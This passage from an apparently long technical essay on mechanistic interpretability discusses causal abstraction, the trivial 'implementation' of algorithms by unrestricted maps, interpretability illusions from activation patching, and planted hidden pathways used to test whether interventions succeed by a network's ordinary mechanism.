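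The network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce each answer. It doesn't have to compute the order of the names, because whoever builds the map works out the algorithm's answers and writes them into it. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They also note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

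### Learning maps for trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to find out which are learnable in practice. For identity maps, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best group of neurons for each variable. Linear maps multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix, as in distributed alignment search. Non-linear maps use a reversible residual network, whose computation can be run backwards exactly. Adding layers or neurons to this network makes the map more complex.

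On hierarchical equality, they trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer to more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithms that compare the pairs fell in the third layer, as it had in the original experiments with distributed alignment search. With non-linear maps, it was close to 100% in every layer. The drop therefore doesn't show that information about the comparisons has gone, only that a linear map can no longer get at it. When Sutter and colleagues gave the network random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of more than 80% in the first layer. (The inputs here are real-valued vectors, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this task.)

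No map worked for the algorithm that copies the first item into a variable and does all the comparing in the last step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, about chance. Sutter and colleagues suspected that the reversible network was too small to fit the required map. With 1,000 training examples, the reversible network reached an IIA above 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it stayed below 55% even on the training data. The trained network kept at least some information about the first item, since no two of the 1.28 million sampled inputs gave the same activations. But inputs that agreed on both comparisons could have almost identical activations. In the third layer, the closest activations for such inputs were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed on at least one comparison. Geiger, Harding and Icard's statement that reversible networks could not learn the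 maps whose existence the theorem guarantees applies only to this algorithm.

On IOI, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. With non-linear maps, all four had an IIA of 100% at random initialisation. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

A network that can't do the task can still score 100% on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because most swaps put it into a state that no sentence produces, and training the map determines the activation vector for that state. Strictly, the algorithm is not an abstraction of such a network, since the two already disagree on ordinary sentences. IIA on swaps alone doesn't measure that disagreement, so researchers also have to report the network's accuracy on ordinary sentences.

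As training advances, a simpler map is enough. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn IOI around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every step, including the first. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

### A circuit without the second comparison

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example of a translation that looks illegitimate. In the XNOR algorithm, $B_1$ and $B_2$ each record whether a pair of inputs is equal, and the answer is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ match. A different circuit, $M^*$, computes $D_1$ the same way as $B_1$, but it computes $D_2$ directly from all four inputs, and $D_2$ is already the final answer. The last step copies $D_2$ to the output.

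No variable in $M^*$ holds the second comparison, but a translation recovers it:

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$$

This works because $D_2$ is 1 exactly when the two comparisons agree. If we know the first comparison and whether the second one agrees with it, we know the second. The translation is invertible, and applying it to $M^*$ gives the XNOR algorithm. Interventions translate too, as the input (1, 1, 1, 0) illustrates:

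| Intervention on the algorithm | $B_1$, $B_2$, answer | Matching change in $M^*$ | $D_1$, $D_2$, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | None | 1, 0, 0 |
| Set $B_1$ to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Set $D_1$ to 0 and make $D_2$ report whether the second pair is unequal | 0, 1, 1 |
| Set $B_2$ to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Make $D_2$ copy $D_1$ | 1, 1, 1 |

The answers always agree, but the changes on the right are odd. Setting one variable of the algorithm requires giving $D_2$ a new function, where an ordinary intervention would set a single value. Setting $D_1$ alone never affects the output of $M^*$, whereas $B_1$ always affects the output of the XNOR algorithm. If we allow this translation, $M^*$ implements the algorithm, though most people would hesitate to say that it solves the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results.

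### Translations that keep variables separate

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves a result that identifies what goes wrong in $M^*$. The paper starts from a representation whose coordinates fall into blocks, one for each concept, and assumes that a constructive abstraction already links the blocks to the concepts. It shows that the changes of coordinates certain to preserve every such abstraction are invertible changes within each block, linear or not, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, as long as the researcher keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept.

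Changes that mix blocks do not have this guarantee. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with two binary variables, where the new coordinates are $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ (1 if the two differ) and $y_2 = x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$, much as setting $B_2$ to 1 in $M^*$ means copying $D_1$ into $D_2$. Recovering $x_1$ now takes both new coordinates, so the two concepts no longer have separate parts of the representation.

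A change that mixes blocks can still be harmless for a particular abstraction. Suppose there are four binary variables and the first concept is $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Using $\oplus$ to add $x_3$ to both $x_1$ and $x_2$ mixes the blocks, but the two additions cancel, so the concept keeps its value.

Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on autoencoders, networks that encode data and reconstruct it. They trained eleven on synthetic data with two known concepts and kept the five that reconstructed the data accurately. In one of the five, they turned an instruction such as "set the first concept to this value" into an edit of one block, then carried the edit over to the other four with fitted maps between blocks. The edited outputs were nearly as accurate as ordinary reconstructions, with normalised squared errors of at most 0.012. The setting was favourable because the architecture matched the process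 that generated the data and the researchers used concept labels to match the blocks.

The theorem shows how far a researcher can redescribe a representation once they have a good alignment, but not how to find that alignment. If we start from the neurons and treat each as a block, even the rotation in distributed alignment search mixes blocks.

### Restricting maps to linear ones

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. This excludes the translation for $M^*$, since XNOR is not a linear function of its inputs. Another reason for the restriction is that later parts of a system can probably read out linearly decodable information easily, as Geiger, Harding and Icard note.

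Sutter and colleagues provide good evidence for the restriction in an experiment where they knew the right answer. The task is to decide whether the third and fourth of six items are equal and, in addition, either the first two or the last two are equal. One algorithm, And-Or, computes the "or" first and then the "and". The other, And-Or-And, computes two "ands" and joins them with an "or". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm in its second layer and then tested both algorithms on both networks:

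| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA with linear maps | IIA with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or | about 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 0.65 | 1.00 |

Linear maps, unlike non-linear maps, distinguished the algorithm the network used from its rival. However, the training method had placed the variables in particular neurons, where a linear map could easily find them. Networks that learn without such guidance may store variables differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these, the direction of a vector encodes which symbol occurred and its order of magnitude encodes the position, so no linear map can separate the positions. They add that nobody has found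 a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though this is weak evidence against such representations when most searches use linear maps.

The restriction to linear mappings therefore makes negative results hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in column arithmetic within two post-trained versions of a language model. The researchers trained a rotation so that swapping part of the activation between two problems would swap the carry and change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swaps gave the expected answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The models may not store a carry at that point, or they may store it non-linearly, and the results of a linear search can't show which.

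Positive results with linear maps also need careful interpretation. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes gave a higher interchange intervention accuracy than the model's own accuracy on the indirect object identification task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and fixes the map in advance instead of fitting it. The method prunes a network and treats the remaining activations as the high-level variables. Because these variables are the network's own units, a researcher who wants to know whether a network compares two pairs of items still needs a map from those units to the comparisons.

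### Penalising complexity

Researchers could instead allow any map but count its complexity against the claim. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* defends a similar idea in the older debate about Putnam's rock. A list of consecutive integers can "implement" any computation if we match each integer to a step, but the matching only lists the steps, so the whole computation is in the mapping. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof likewise contain the algorithm's answer for every swap.

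Interpretability researchers had this debate earlier about probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property on its own, so its success doesn't show that the network represents or uses that property. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from that debate, none of which settled the question. The remedies include controls for how much a probe can memorise, explicit trade-offs between accuracy and complexity, and probes chosen for their short description length.

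The Pythia results suggest that a map's complexity is informative, since simpler maps began to work as the model learned the task. They also provide a minimum standard. If a map of a given size scores 100% on an untrained network, the same score on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

Below that size, nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity. A complexity penalty could also make a change of encoding look like the loss of an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues trained a network on the six-item task without steering it towards either algorithm. Early in training, linear maps fitted And-Or-And increasingly well in the last two layers, but the fit then worsened. Non-linear maps fitted it throughout. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network kept the algorithm but moved to a non-linear encoding.

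### Testing maps on new inputs

A map that merely stores the right answer for each swap should fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found such a failure on IOI. Their main experiment used new test sentences, but the names in them had appeared in training. When they tested with entirely different names, even a complex map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. Requiring the map to work on new names therefore separated the trained network from the untrained one without assuming that representations are linear.

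Testing a map on new inputs of the same kind does not always show whether the network uses the algorithm, though. On hierarchical equality, the test vectors were also new, and the map for the untrained network still scored over 80%. On the six-item task, non-linear maps fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly on held-out data, so testing on new inputs did not separate the two algorithms. A flexible map can learn a general rule rather than just memorise answers, and it then generalises whether or not the network uses that rule. How demanding the test is depends on how the test inputs differ from the training inputs, and researchers have to choose and report that difference.

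### Requiring representations first

Some philosophers would rule out strange mappings by requiring them to fit what the physical states represent, as determined independently of the mapping. In $M^*$, we might say that $D_2$ represents the answer to the whole task, so no mapping may treat it as part of a record of the second pair.

This requirement needs an independent account of what internal states represent, and there may be no such account for states between input and output. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that, on many accounts, the causal role of such a state determines what it represents. But to describe that role we need to know which variables the system has and how they affect one another, which is what the choice of mapping was supposed to determine. They also argue that an interventionist theory of explanation cannot justify the requirement, since the translated interventions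 already give all the control that such a theory requires.

### Cheap implementation and good explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's consequence. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some allowed translation makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. They are inclined to accept this even when every translation is allowed, in which case $M^*$ implements the XNOR algorithm. They read the proof as a method for controlling the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, one at a time and without disturbing the others. They attribute the intuition that $M^*$ doesn't "really" use the algorithm to our standards for explanation.

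Researchers usually want to predict what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training, rather than explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child uses the XNOR algorithm and can distinguish up from down, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the same comparison applies. A mapping supports such predictions only if the system treats the new inputs as instances of the old variables. The difference also matters for training, since correcting an error in $B_1$ would correct the XNOR algorithm's answers, whereas correcting the same error in $D_1$ would not change the output of $M^*$.

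Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models behave on variants of a task. In such cases researchers learn something from the algorithm that they would not learn from a list of past answers.

The weakness of this position is that it makes "implements" less informative than most researchers intend. With unrestricted maps, saying that a transformer implements a particular algorithm for IOI adds almost nothing to saying that it solves IOI and is large enough. The control that the theorem provides is also peculiar, because building the intervention requires first working out the algorithm's answer and then finding an activation that produces it. And if the quality of an explanation depends on what its users want to predict, there may be no single answer to which algorithm a network really uses.

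Researchers can avoid most of this by including the restriction in the claim. The claim that some map aligns this algorithm with the model is nearly always true, so it is uninformative. A more specific claim is that a linear map fitted on sentences with one set of names reaches an IIA of 95% on sentences with another set. This may well be false, and it is false of the untrained Pythia model, where even more flexible maps failed.

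## When interventions create states the network never reaches by itself

The proof about unrestricted maps depended on internal states that no sentence produces. Everyday patching also creates such states, because it combines an activation from one run with the remaining activations of another. An effect claim can be true however unusual the resulting state is. But if the patch changes the output through a computation that never takes place in ordinary runs, the mechanism claim that a researcher draws from that effect is false.

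### Combinations that no input produces

The natural range of a network is the set of internal states it reaches on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a circle to show how easily a patch leaves it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and on all ordinary inputs of some class their values lie within a circle of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one input puts the layer at $(r, 0)$ and another puts it at $(0, r)$. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

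$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r$$

Each coordinate has a value that it takes on some ordinary input, but the combination lies 41% further out than any ordinary state can.

Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates is certain to keep states within the natural range only if that range contains every combination of the values the coordinates take separately. A convex range must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The small XNOR network meets the condition for its two pairs of hidden units, because any first pair of inputs can occur with any second pair. It does not meet the condition for single units, because taking $h_1$ from the state (1, 0) and $h_2$ from the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which no binary inputs produce.

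Grant and colleagues compared ordinary activations in language models with those produced by three common methods. The first adds the difference between two class averages to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), patches activations along learned directions. All three moved activations away from their ordinary distribution by more than two ordinary samples differ from each other. Conclusions from these methods could still be correct, because the shift may not affect later layers.

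### A patch that works by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network in which the difference matters. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also equals $x$, but it is causally disconnected because its output weight is 0, so changing it cannot affect $y$. The second unit is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input. Copying its value from another run therefore changes nothing, but setting it to any nonzero value would change $y$.

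Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which runs diagonally between the first two units. Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activation that lies in that direction. If $h'$ is the hidden state on a source input $x'$, the patched state is

$$h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v = (x, 0, x) + \frac{x'-x}{2}\,(1, 1, 0) = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right)$$

and the output is

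$$y = 2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$$

This is exactly the output for the source input, as if the diagonal direction stored the input and the patch had replaced it. But the third unit still has its old value. The two runs differ along $v$ only because of the disconnected first unit, and the patch turns that difference into a value of the second unit that no input produces. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, patches of different parts of the hidden layer give:

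| Patched from the source run | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal direction $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Replacing one direction within the first two units has the largest possible effect, even though replacing both units completely has none. A researcher who tested only the direction might conclude that the network transmits its input along the diagonal.

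### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a weaker version of this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads, which signal the repeated name's position, and the Name Mover Heads, which use that signal. Wang and colleagues, however, had found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search its hidden activations for a single direction that would make the model behave as if the names had come in the opposite order. They ran the same search in the residual stream after layer 8.

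The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes along them do not affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into its disconnected part and the rest, and patched along each separately. The residual stream has no fully disconnected dimensions, so there they separated the part that the Name Mover Heads cannot use to compute their attention. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. A fall above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

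| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Its connected part | 14% | 128% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 14% |

Removing the disconnected part hardly changes the effect in the residual stream but eliminates most of it in the MLP, where that part does nothing alone. Patching all the MLP activations slightly helps the model. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so DAS had not just memorised its training examples. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

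They also patched facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. For a pair such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", DAS found directions in many MLP layers that switched the answer from one city to the other. The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. Each such patch corresponds to a ROME-style edit of the layer's output matrix. This may explain why ROME can change a fact in layers where causal tracing finds little, since an edit can create a route from the subject to a new answer even if the layer never stored the old one.

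Makelov and colleagues expect such directions wherever an MLP sits between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so one direction in its hidden activations reflects the signal, mostly in dimensions that its output matrix discards. Another direction would write the signal to the stream if anything activated it, because the matrix can produce any vector in the stream. The sum of the two directions behaves like the diagonal in the small network. They advise searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send information past the patch at that token, and checking how the direction works as well as what it does to the output.

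### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the cases as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons.

Wu and colleagues also object that the test for illusions classifies genuine directions as illusions. The third unit of the small network carries the input, and its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). For $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, they calculate that the connected part alone raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The same calculation for the diagonal direction gives 2.6, or 40%, so the supposed illusion does better on the test than the genuine direction. These figures assume that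 the connected part keeps its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 in both cases, because this network has only one connected direction. Either way, the test fails to separate the third unit from the diagonal. In GPT-2 the connected part has 768 dimensions, so rescaling does not guarantee the same output for every direction, and the patch of the whole MLP provides separate evidence.

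Another objection concerns the choice of variables. Suppose we describe the first two units by the diagonal $v$ and the direction perpendicular to it, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. On an ordinary input, $v$ then contributes $x$ to the output, the perpendicular direction contributes $-x$, and the third unit contributes $x$:

$$y = x - x + x$$

On this description, the diagonal carries a copy of the input, which another direction cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network and admit they have no general definition of the true explanation. For GPT-2, they still prefer the view that the MLP plays no part in the task. Pairs of cancelling directions would exist in almost every MLP between two communicating components, whatever its weights, and they find it implausible that all those MLPs contribute.

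The two sides also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues found about the same rate, compared with 70% for the residual stream, and read it as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, and that three with an effect this size would be enough to reverse the prediction.

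The factual experiments have a different weakness, which is that Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this can at most align the model with a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer, and that the directions would probably fail on other facts. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-authored both this version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

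Wu and colleagues expect ordinary activations to vary in disconnected dimensions, so they expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common, but they consider the evidence for illusions in real language models weak. They also write that interchange interventions stay among the states that data can produce. This holds for the value along the patched direction, but not for the whole state in the small network, where (3, 2, 1) is not of the form $(x, 0, x)$.

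Much of this disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. "Patching along this direction in the layer 8 MLP lowers the logit difference by 47%" is true, and Wu and colleagues do not dispute it. "The layer 8 MLP sends the Name Mover Heads information about which name came first" has little support, because replacing all of the MLP's activations with their values for the opposite name order leaves the model's preference intact. Whether the direction itself carries this information depends on whether we count the two contributions that cancel or only their sum.

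### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues divide departures from the natural range by what they do to the later computation. A departure is harmless for many claims if the later layers ignore it. Let $\psi$ be the computation that follows the intervention and $X$ a set of internal states. The behavioural null space contains the changes that never affect the result:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x)\ \text{for all } x \in X\,\}$$

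Patching the third unit in the small network, for example, produces (1, 0, 5), a state that no input produces. It differs from the ordinary state (5, 0, 5) only in the first unit, which is disconnected. Nonlinear layers can also be unaffected by differences between states. If they respond only to the sign of a value, a patch may combine magnitudes that never occur together without changing anything that follows.

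A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four activations $h$ and three later units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three units is positive. Each class has two ordinary states. The researcher takes the average state of class A, subtracts the average state of class B, and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B state, hoping to turn it into class A.

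| State | $h$ | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

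Both patches succeed, but on the first class B input the whole effect comes from $u_3$, which is 0 on every ordinary input. That success is therefore no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. On the second input, the patched state also never occurs on ordinary inputs, but the later units take exactly the values they have on the first class A input. A researcher who looked only at the patched layer would treat the two cases alike.

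A hidden pathway may also have consequences that the experiment misses. In an extension of the example, a context value feeds into a third answer, C. The patch still gives A in some contexts but gives C in others, even though those contexts would not lead to C on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and nobody can rule it out without testing every context.

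Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A change in the behavioural null space doesn't affect the final output but may alter an intermediate layer, so it can be harmless for a claim about the output and harmful for a claim about that layer. A researcher may make such a change deliberately, to check that later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the harmless departures without first deciding which claims matter, and they leave open how to recognise harmful ones in a trained network.

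### Pathways planted on purpose

In a trained network, nobody knows which patches succeed by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream across 928 configurations, some with pathways and some without. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and continuing sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

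A planted unit responds to one direction $u$ in the input $z$ of a later MLP:

$$a = \max(0,\ u\cdot z - b)$$

Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot z$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit never fires on those prompts and the model's answers stay the same. When an intervention pushes the later layer beyond the threshold, the unit fires and shifts the answer. To label an intervention, Liu and Chen rerun it with the pathways switched off. If a successful intervention then loses its effect on the answer, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

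An intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism even when the activation it creates is close to ordinary ones. Liu and Chen tested whether distance from ordinary activations separates these successes from genuine ones. They scored each distance measure by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest ordinary activation and the distance from the local surface of ordinary activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to ordinary states than genuine ones were. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through the planted pathways, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. They made these pathways strong,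 so naturally occurring ones may behave differently.

Their alternative looks at the rest of the network:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token over ordinary runs, separately for each answer. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Perform the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference.
3. Repeat it with every later MLP neuron clamped to its range for that answer.
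4. Divide the loss in logit difference by the typical logit difference in ordinary runs.

A score of 0 means the decision does not depend on activity outside the ordinary ranges. A score above 1 means such activity supplies more than a typical margin between the two answers. The test can be run without knowing where the pathways are. For pathways that add new units or drive existing neurons beyond their ranges, it identified wrong-mechanism successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 in all four models. This was the easy case, because clamping a normally silent unit is almost the same as switching the pathway off.

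In the hard case, which resembles the circle, Liu and Chen spread some pathways over 128 existing neurons and kept each neuron within its range, so that only the combination was unusual. Clamping single neurons cannot detect an unusual combination, and the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version of the test that first moves each layer's activity towards similar ordinary activity scored 0.73 to 0.85 on the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but on pronouns it scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. The test also does not cover pathways through attention heads or other tokens.

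Searches for directions were especially likely to find the planted pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, and these pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47 and 76% in Qwen. DAS adjusts a direction until the output is right, and its objective doesn't favour the pathway the model normally uses. These experiments patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Patching there prevents information from bypassing the intervention, but the patched activation can still cause unusual activity in a later layer.

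### How often unmodified models do this

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the models without planted pathways. Of the successful full, average-difference and ordinary DAS patches, at most 0.8% scored above 1 in any model and task, and none did in Qwen.

They also tried to provoke failures by preventing DAS from using the direction it had found before and the main directions in which activations vary. When they excluded only one of these main directions, DAS still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, and none of the 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that representations are widely spread.

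Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes scored above 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. On pronouns, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from patches at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had gone beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because they cannot confirm the route without a planted pathway. Later components may also compensate for the clamping, as in self-repair, and distort the score.

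The low rates elsewhere are good evidence against hidden pathways that involve single neurons leaving their ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% of those where each neuron stayed in its range and only the combination of values was unusual. GPT-2 and Pythia could therefore contain many cases of the second kind that the test missed.

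### Adding a normality condition

A mechanism claim is about how the network ordinarily operates, so its truth condition must exclude interventions that succeed through hidden pathways. Researchers can restrict the intervention, restrict the states that follow it, or give up the mechanism claim.

Suppose we count only interventions that leave the layer in a state some ordinary input produces. In the three-unit network, ordinary states have the form $(x, 0, x)$, so this rule excludes the diagonal patch, but it also excludes changing the first or third unit alone. The only patch it permits replaces the whole layer, and that patch cannot show that the third unit affects the output and the first does not. When two activations always vary together, a researcher has to create a state no ordinary input produces to find out which one affects the output.

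A looser version keeps interventions close to ordinary states without requiring an exact match. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for moving an activation away from the average ordinary activation with the same values of the high-level variables. In a language model, a small penalty reduced this divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions trained with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and the results with planted pathways support this warning.

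Projecting a patched activation back onto ordinary ones can still leave it in a state that no input produces. In the example with two classes, Grant and colleagues project onto the set of all weighted averages of class A states. The nearest point for both patched inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the later units sum to 0, so both patches now fail. No input produces this point, and the network doesn't assign it to class A. The projection therefore also removes the success whose later computation was entirely ordinary.

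A condition on the later states would accept that success and reject the other one. It is closer to what a mechanism claim means, because such a claim is about which computations produce the output, not how familiar the inserted vector looks. Liu and Chen turned such a condition into a penalty on unusual activity in the later MLPs. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes dominated by planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came mainly from the visible kinds of pathway.

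The condition also depends on where the later computation begins. In the three-unit network, only the output follows the hidden layer, and an output of 5 is ordinary, so the diagonal patch meets the condition. It fails only if we also require the second unit to keep its ordinary value of 0, which brings the output back to 1. A claim of this kind must therefore specify which units' states have to stay ordinary and whether the requirement covers combinations of those states.

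The remaining choice is to make a narrower claim that doesn't describe what the model does without intervention. "Patching along this direction gives the output for the source input" is true of the three-unit network without any condition on normality. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to steer a model, and Liu and Chen accept that unusual computation can be unobjectionable for claims about control. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They count a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a feature's role in the mechanism, and ask for tests of alternative pathways before calling the evidence strong.

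### Which inputs count as ordinary

Every version of the normality condition refers to a set of ordinary inputs, but the network does not determine that set. In the example with two classes, $u_3$ belongs to a hidden pathway because neither class A input activates it. Suppose we add an input whose state is (1, 1, 1, 0), so that $u_3$ is active. The pathway then becomes one of the ordinary ways to recognise class A, and the claim that the network never uses $u_3$ changes from true to false even though the weights are the same.

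Liu and Chen guaranteed that their pathways were silent on the benchmark prompts, which came from a few templates, but not on all text. They estimated the ordinary ranges from the same templates, and they note that a separate natural sample would make a stricter reference. A wider sample might show that an apparently unusual activation is common elsewhere, as with GPT-2's backup heads. But it might also widen the ranges so much that activity which never occurs on the task counts as normal.

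The boundary is also partly conventional. If a range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile, each neuron lies outside it in about 0.2% of the runs that defined it. An MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so an ordinary run averages about six neurons per layer outside their ranges. Requiring every neuron to stay within its range would therefore make most ordinary runs count as abnormal. The clamping test avoids this problem by measuring how much the decision depends on the part of the activations that falls outside the ranges.

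Researchers should choose inputs that suit the purpose of the claim. To explain how a model completes IOI sentences, they can use IOI sentences, provided the claim is limited to them. To learn what a deployed model might do, they need the inputs it will receive in use, including rare ones and those designed to make it fail. Such inputs may activate a pathway that is inactive on every benchmark prompt.

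## What the names given to internal variables refer to

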